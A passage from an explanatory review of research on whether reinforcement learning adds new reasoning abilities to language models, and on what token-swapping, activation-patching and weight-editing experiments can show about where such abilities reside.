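These problems are hard because of the token limit. The pretrained model knew every rule, and with more tokens it might have solved some of the problems one step at a time. The experiment therefore shows that RL can create new, shorter procedures, but not that it enabled the model to solve problems that are hard for other reasons.

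### Simplifying Boolean circuits

The same researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logical circuits. A circuit is a series of operations called gates, such as "exclusive or" (⊕), which is true if exactly one input is true. The model had to reduce each circuit to its simplest form within 128 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to remove one gate at a time, with meaningless tokens replacing the gates' usual names. RL then rewarded correct final answers.

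The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that could be simplified one gate at a time within the limit. It rarely solved the others, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits on the four harder levels. All these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

The model could apply its shortcuts to new variables. It reduced X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) to X in all 20 circuits where this was possible. In 7 of 9 cases, it also applied a related shortcut that RL had never required. But it never reduced (X AND Y) OR X to X, a structurally different shortcut, in 11 opportunities.

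This result is closer to ordinary practice, but it compares the RL-trained model with a fine-tuned model rather than the original base model. Fine-tuning on single-gate steps may have made the model less likely to combine steps it could already combine, and RL may have partly reversed this. Testing the original Qwen3-4B on the same circuits, with a prompt that explains the tokens, would help show whether RL added a new ability or restored an existing one.

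### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. Each skill was predicting what a function does to a string. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, then g(f("abc")) is "cbaa". The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training. RL on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle new combinations, including those of more than two functions. The ability to combine skills also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

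In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they already do well, so tests on such tasks can't show what RL adds.

In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both. This agrees with the result for single functions, because the training contained no combined problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on a number puzzle did generalise to larger problems and to solutions with new structures. The puzzle requires combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so every training problem already involved several operations.

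*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile. The study used RL to train a model on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. RL helped considerably if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The difference may be because Yuan and colleagues began RL with combinations of two functions, which their model could sometimes get right by chance, whereas the longer chains may have produced too few successes to learn from.

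### Which training problems make learning possible

A theoretical result supports this explanation. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues studied a task in which a model is given the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point on one of them, and must name the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always do this in a single step. A one-layer transformer can do it by writing out intermediate points.

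The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that wandered back and forth along the right chain could score almost perfectly. But Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that RL teaches a simplified one-layer transformer the efficient method, following the links forward one by one, if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then also solves longer examples than those it trained on. Without enough of these easy examples, learning becomes impractical as chains get longer, and even an exponentially long training run leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

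Near the end of a chain, one correct step often decides the answer, so the reward indicates which step was good. Far from the end, the many random steps that follow obscure the effect of any single choice. The proof covers a much simpler model than those used in practice, though the researchers report supporting experiments with Qwen-based models on mathematics. The proof also assumes that the model starts with some competence, so it describes how RL can turn occasional correct steps into a reliable procedure.

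### Rare or absent?

A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so every possible solution has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. An experiment can therefore only show that a solution is rare. If its probability is p, the chance of finding it at least once in k independent attempts is

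1 − (1 − p)^k

| Probability per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

A solution that a model produces on average once in 10,000 attempts will usually not appear in a test with 1,024 attempts. There were no successes in 16,384 attempts across the 16 problems at level 5 of the invented language, so the average success rate was probably below about 1 in 5,500, but it could still have been 1 in 10,000.

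RL can find solutions that a test of the base model misses, because training generates far more responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. A useful reasoning step that appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses would occur about 500 times even if training did not encourage it. Once RL makes that step more common, the model can combine it with others in ways that may have been far too rare to appear in any test of the base model.

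Whether RL adds abilities therefore depends on what it means for the base model to have one:

| The base model has an ability if | Does RL add abilities? |
|---|---|
| A correct solution has any probability above zero | No, because this is true of almost any solution |
| It already has all the necessary component skills | No in the composition experiments, where researchers taught these skills first |
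| It finds a correct answer within about 1,000 attempts | Rarely on standard mathematics tests, but yes for the hardest problems in the invented language |
| It finds a correct answer by sound reasoning within about 1,000 attempts | Yes according to Wen and colleagues, though the hand checks by Yue and colleagues point the other way |
| It usually succeeds on the first attempt | Yes, whenever RL makes an unreliable solution reliable |

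The elicitation account is right under the first two definitions and wrong under the last. Experiments can settle the question only under the middle two, where the answer varies with the task, the training data and the number of attempts.

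## What can these experiments establish about where an ability resides?

In many experiments on reasoning training, researchers transfer something from the trained model to the base model, see accuracy rise, and conclude that the difference between the models lies in what they transferred. This conclusion about location is an inference, and it can be wrong even if the measured rise in accuracy is right.

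Researchers who claim that the gain resides in the transferred part also need to show that removing that part from the trained model removes the gain, and that removing other parts of the same size has much less effect. Even then, the part may only pass on a result that the model computed elsewhere.

### Five decisive choices

Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains five decisive choices, such as whether to split the problem into cases, and the answer is correct only if all five are right. The base model makes each choice correctly with probability 0.6 and the trained model with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Their accuracies are

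base model: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or about 8%

trained model: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, or about 59%

If the trained model supplies only those five tokens, the hybrid also scores 59%. Swapping 0.5% of the tokens closes the whole gap.

Training could have produced these numbers by teaching the model when to use a skill it already had. The base model might have a checking routine that leads to the right choice 90% of the time, but use it at only half of the decisive points. If it is right 30% of the time at the other points, its average accuracy is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. Training could then raise accuracy to 90% just by making the model use the routine at every decisive point.

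Training could also have added a new computation. For example, the base model might have no checking routine and rely on a rule of thumb that is right 60% of the time, and training might replace that rule with something better.

Token swapping gives the same result whether training elicited an ability or created it, so a high recovery rate from a few tokens can't distinguish the two. An experiment without the trained model could distinguish them by using a cue or steering vector to try to trigger the checking routine in the base model. If the routine already existed, running it at all five points would raise accuracy to 59%. If it didn't, the cue or vector would have nothing to trigger.

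### What the donor contributes

In most of the hybrids, the trained model reads the whole response and influences it at every step. These experiments show that a few choices matter, but they don't show that the base model could make them. In an extreme case, a 0.6B base model with an 8B donor outperformed the reasoning-trained version of the same 0.6B model, so the donor must have supplied something that training the small model did not.

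The donor can help even without supplying a token, because its disagreement with the base model helps predict which responses are wrong. Shen and colleagues averaged the 100 highest disagreement scores in each of the base model's responses to make this prediction. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Disagreement reached 0.851 on GSM8K and 0.773 on MATH-500, compared with 0.817 and 0.718 for the base model's own entropy. Entropy was nearly as informative, but disagreement contained some extra information about mistakes. A program that intervenes wherever the models disagree therefore brings in information from the donor that something may be wrong.

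Using the base model's own top choice at the same positions is a better control for this than replacing tokens at random positions, which shows only whether the choice of positions matters. In the example with five choices, if the base model gives the right token a probability of 60% every time, greedy decoding always picks it and solves every problem without a donor. If the right token is instead the base model's top choice at only 60% of the decisive points, greedy decoding brings no improvement.

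Zhang and colleagues found a gain on AIME from the trained model's later tokens, and the base model's top choices explained only a small part of it. On a few of the hardest problems, they replaced the trained model's tokens with random candidates from the base model. None of the 480 resulting responses were correct, compared with 3 of 480 with the trained model's tokens. This difference is too small to support a conclusion.

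In both controls, the trained model still determined the positions. The opening-word experiments did not use the trained model during generation, so their high recovery rates on MATH-500 are better evidence of what a base model can do than equally high rates from token swapping.

### Where a difference appears and where the model computes it

If researchers copied the trained model's entire residual stream into the base model after the last layer, the base model would write almost exactly what the trained model would. The recovery rate would be about 100%, but this wouldn't show that the last layer does any reasoning, because the stream at that point contains the results of all the earlier layers.

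The same problem affects experiments on smaller parts of a model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with two fine-tuned versions of it. The models read which object was in each of seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time and both fine-tuned versions 82%, although the fine-tuning used only arithmetic.

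In Llama-7B, the researchers identified 72 attention heads that solve this task in four stages:

1. Structure readers collect information about the part of the text that describes the box.
2. Position detectors work out where in the text the right object is.
3. Position transmitters pass this position to the last token of the prompt.
4. Value fetchers use the position to find the object and copy it to the output.

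They then identified the corresponding heads in the fine-tuned models and copied the outputs of one group at a time into Llama-7B while both models read the same text. Copying the value fetchers' outputs brought Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned models' level. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also improved its performance considerably.

This doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers themselves, because their outputs depend on the position information they receive and on how earlier layers have represented the object. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes partly from additional heads and partly from better encoding by the original ones, but they did not separate the two.

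Copying weights instead of activations can help locate an ability, because a head with the trained model's weights still has to work with the base model's inputs. Gupta and colleagues used both methods to study why models give in to misleading cues. In three models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they produced without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had changed, compared with at most 8% for random heads. But when they copied the base model's query and output weights for the main heads into the aligned model, the aligned model gave in almost as often as before.

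The heads therefore transmit the effect of the cue, but those weights do not account for the difference between the base and aligned models. This negative result is more convincing because a positive control showed that the method can detect a difference. Copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into its base made the base model give in more often. No comparable pair of experiments on reasoning training has shown both which heads transmit the gain and whether their weights produce it.

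### Where a change works

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the original computation took place where the researchers made the edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by a method called causal tracing:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and a program records its activations.
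2. The model reads the prompt again with random noise added to the name of the subject. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92% to 0.1%.
3. The program restores the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers appear to hold.

The researchers then used ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to a single MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. If causal tracing shows where to change a fact, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. But at layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13. Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

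ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within each layer for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing does show where a model carries information, but that where a change would be most effective is a different question. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

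Researchers have raised a base model's accuracy by editing one matrix in the last layer, and have obtained most of RL's gain with different thirds of a model frozen. These results show where a change can be enough to improve reasoning, but not where ordinary training makes that change. Researchers should therefore test changes of the same size elsewhere in the model. If many work equally well, the original location isn't special. Experiments on facts are only a rough guide to reasoning, because GPT-J can state a fact in a few tokens, while a mathematical solution depends on many steps.

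### Directions that work but may not be in use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer one explanation for why edits can succeed where the model doesn't store the fact. An intervention may open a route through the model that it doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into an output y:

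h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and the signal passes through h₃. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 but copies in the activations from the run on 5 along one direction, which points equally along h₁ and h₂. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

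The network behaves as if its input were 5, but this does not show that the direction represents the input. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0 without the intervention. The intervention used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, while the route through h₃ still carried the original input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model normally continues with "Mary". They copied in activations from a version with the first two names swapped, to test whether the model would then answer "John". They used an optimisation method to find the single direction with the strongest effect in each of two places, an MLP layer and the residual stream just after it.

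| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part later computation ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part later computation ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

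The preference is the difference between the two names' scores, and a reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average. Copying the whole MLP layer did not reduce the preference, but copying one direction within it clearly did. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

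Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute this interpretation. They regard such directions as real features of how networks represent information, and argue that the test also rejects good explanations. Applied to h₃ in the small network, the test leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the route the network actually uses.

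That calculation does not rescale the shortened direction to length 1, although Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires it. Rescaling raises the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would strengthen their objection. It also raises the output to 5 for the misleading direction, because only one combination of the hidden numbers affects this network's output. Both directions therefore pass the test with rescaling and lose most of their effect without it. The test can't distinguish a used route from an unused one in this network, which supports the broader point that it is not reliable on its own.

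The two groups also disagree about what counts as an effect. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. In their paper, Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that several components may share a signal, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. GPT-2 Small usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial change that rarely affects the final choice. The groups mostly agree on the facts, and both find strong evidence that the residual stream carries the position of the names.

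Steering experiments on reasoning face a similar problem, because an optimiser looks for vectors that produce the desired output, whether or not the trained model uses them. Comparing them with random vectors rules out that any perturbation would help, but the optimised vectors could still work through a normally unused pathway. Researchers could check whether the trained model's activations shift along a vector at the same positions and by a similar amount, and whether removing that direction from the trained model lowers its accuracy. The exchange of the "think subspace" in Qwen3-8B is stronger evidence on this point because it included removal as well as transfer. It also took place in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider misleading results less likely.

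### Why recovery rates don't add up

In the example with five decisive choices, the value of each swap depends on how many others the experimenter has already made:

| Choices made by the trained model | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 19% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 36% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 62% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 100% |

All five choices are equally important, and swapping each one into the base model multiplies accuracy by 1.5. Swapping in only one recovers 8% of the gap, so the effects from five separate tests add up to only 38%. If the experimenter instead starts from the trained model and gives one choice back to the base model, 38% of the gain is lost, so the effects from five separate removals add up to 192%. The share assigned to a choice therefore depends on which other choices are already in place.

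Real models show both patterns. When Wu and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in single attention heads of one GPT-2 layer, copying the best direction in any one head changed 0% of the answers. Copying it in the two most important heads together changed less than 20%, but copying it in the combined output of all the layer's heads changed about 48%. Testing the heads separately would suggest that none of them mattered. In the experiment with boxes, by contrast, the value fetchers recovered the entire gain and the position transmitters recovered a substantial part of it. Their shares add to more than 100% because information passes from one group to the other.

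To measure how two parts interact, researchers need four conditions: neither part, each part alone, and both together. The AIME experiment with "Alright" did not test the later replacements alone, so its shares for the opening and the later tokens apply only when the opening is added first. With more than two parts, researchers can add them in several orders and report the range of each part's contribution.

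### When transfer and removal disagree

A model may also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that when researchers disable a component, later components that are normally inactive can take over. An ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant.

Suppose a base model scores 20% and its trained version scores 90%, and training has added a component and a backup for it. Transferring the main component to the base model raises accuracy to 90%, which recovers the whole gain. Removing it from the trained model activates the backup, so accuracy falls only to 85%, a loss of about 7% of the gain. The two results are consistent because the component is sufficient for the gain but not necessary. Removing the backup as well would lower accuracy to 20%. If researchers don't know which component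 is the backup, they can hold all later components at the values they had before the removal, so that none can compensate.

The box experiment shows how much a result can depend on the type of test. When Prakash and colleagues kept only the original 72 heads active in the two fine-tuned models and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, accuracy was 73% and 72%. They report this as 89% and 88% of the full models' performance. But Llama-7B already scored 66%, so the original heads retained only 7 and 6 points of the 16-point gain, or about 44% and 38%. In contrast, copying the value fetchers' outputs into Llama-7B recovered the whole gain.

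Part of the discrepancy comes from using different heads. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads, and the researchers copied value fetchers from these larger circuits. The additional heads had the same kinds of functions as the original ones, which supports the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning kept the original mechanism. But more than half of the gain depended on heads outside the original circuit.

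A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a part that matters in the trained model may be incompatible with the base model, as with MLPs transplanted from a distilled model.

### Matching claims to evidence

Even a well-designed control is of little use if the test is too small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a finding from neuroscience that studies linking brain differences to behaviour need thousands of participants to be reproducible. Language-model experiments that rely on 30 AIME problems have a similar weakness. If a hybrid's true accuracy is 59% and it answers each problem once, its measured accuracy will be within about 18 points of that in 95% of tests. In the example with five choices, this sampling error alone would move the recovery rate by up to 34 percentage points. With 500 problems, the margins shrink to about 4 and 8 points.

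Researchers who search many layers or directions need to run the final test on problems they didn't use in the search, because the best result of a search is partly luck. A recovery rate is meaningful only if a poor prompt or strict grading hasn't inflated the original gap between the base and reasoning-trained models.

| Type of evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | Control needed |
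|---|---|---|---|
| A few tokens from the trained model recover the gain | A few choices decide most outcomes | Whether the base model could make those choices | The base model's own top choices at the same positions, then a rule that works without the trained model |
| A fixed opening recovers the gain | The base model can solve these problems after a good start | Whether later choices matter on harder problems | Other openings and prompts, and harder problems |
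| Steering guided by the trained model recovers the gain | A few directions can redirect the base model | Whether the trained model uses those directions, and how much its guidance reveals | Random vectors, removal from the trained model, and timing chosen from the base model's activations |
| Copied activations recover the gain | The necessary information is present at that point | Where the model computed it | Copied weights, and random sets of components of equal size |
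| Changing the weights in one place recovers the gain | A change there is enough | Whether ordinary training works by changing that place | Changes of equal size elsewhere, and replacement of the trained weights with the base model's |
| Removing a part lowers the trained model's accuracy | The trained model relies on that part | Whether training changed it | The same removal from the base model, and replacement with the base model's version |
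| Removing a part has no effect | The trained model can manage without it | Whether a backup has taken over | Removal of several parts together, with later components held fixed |
| A feature becomes more active after training | The model's internal states have changed | Whether the change affects its answers | The same text for both models, then transfer and removal of the feature |
| A small weight update recovers the gain | The base model supplies most of the computation | Whether the update activates an old ability or combines old parts into a new one | An equally small update trained on a task the base model certainly doesn't know |
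| The base model succeeds within many attempts | It can sometimes reach a correct answer | Whether its reasoning is sound, and whether it has seen the problem before | Checks of the reasoning, and newly written problems |
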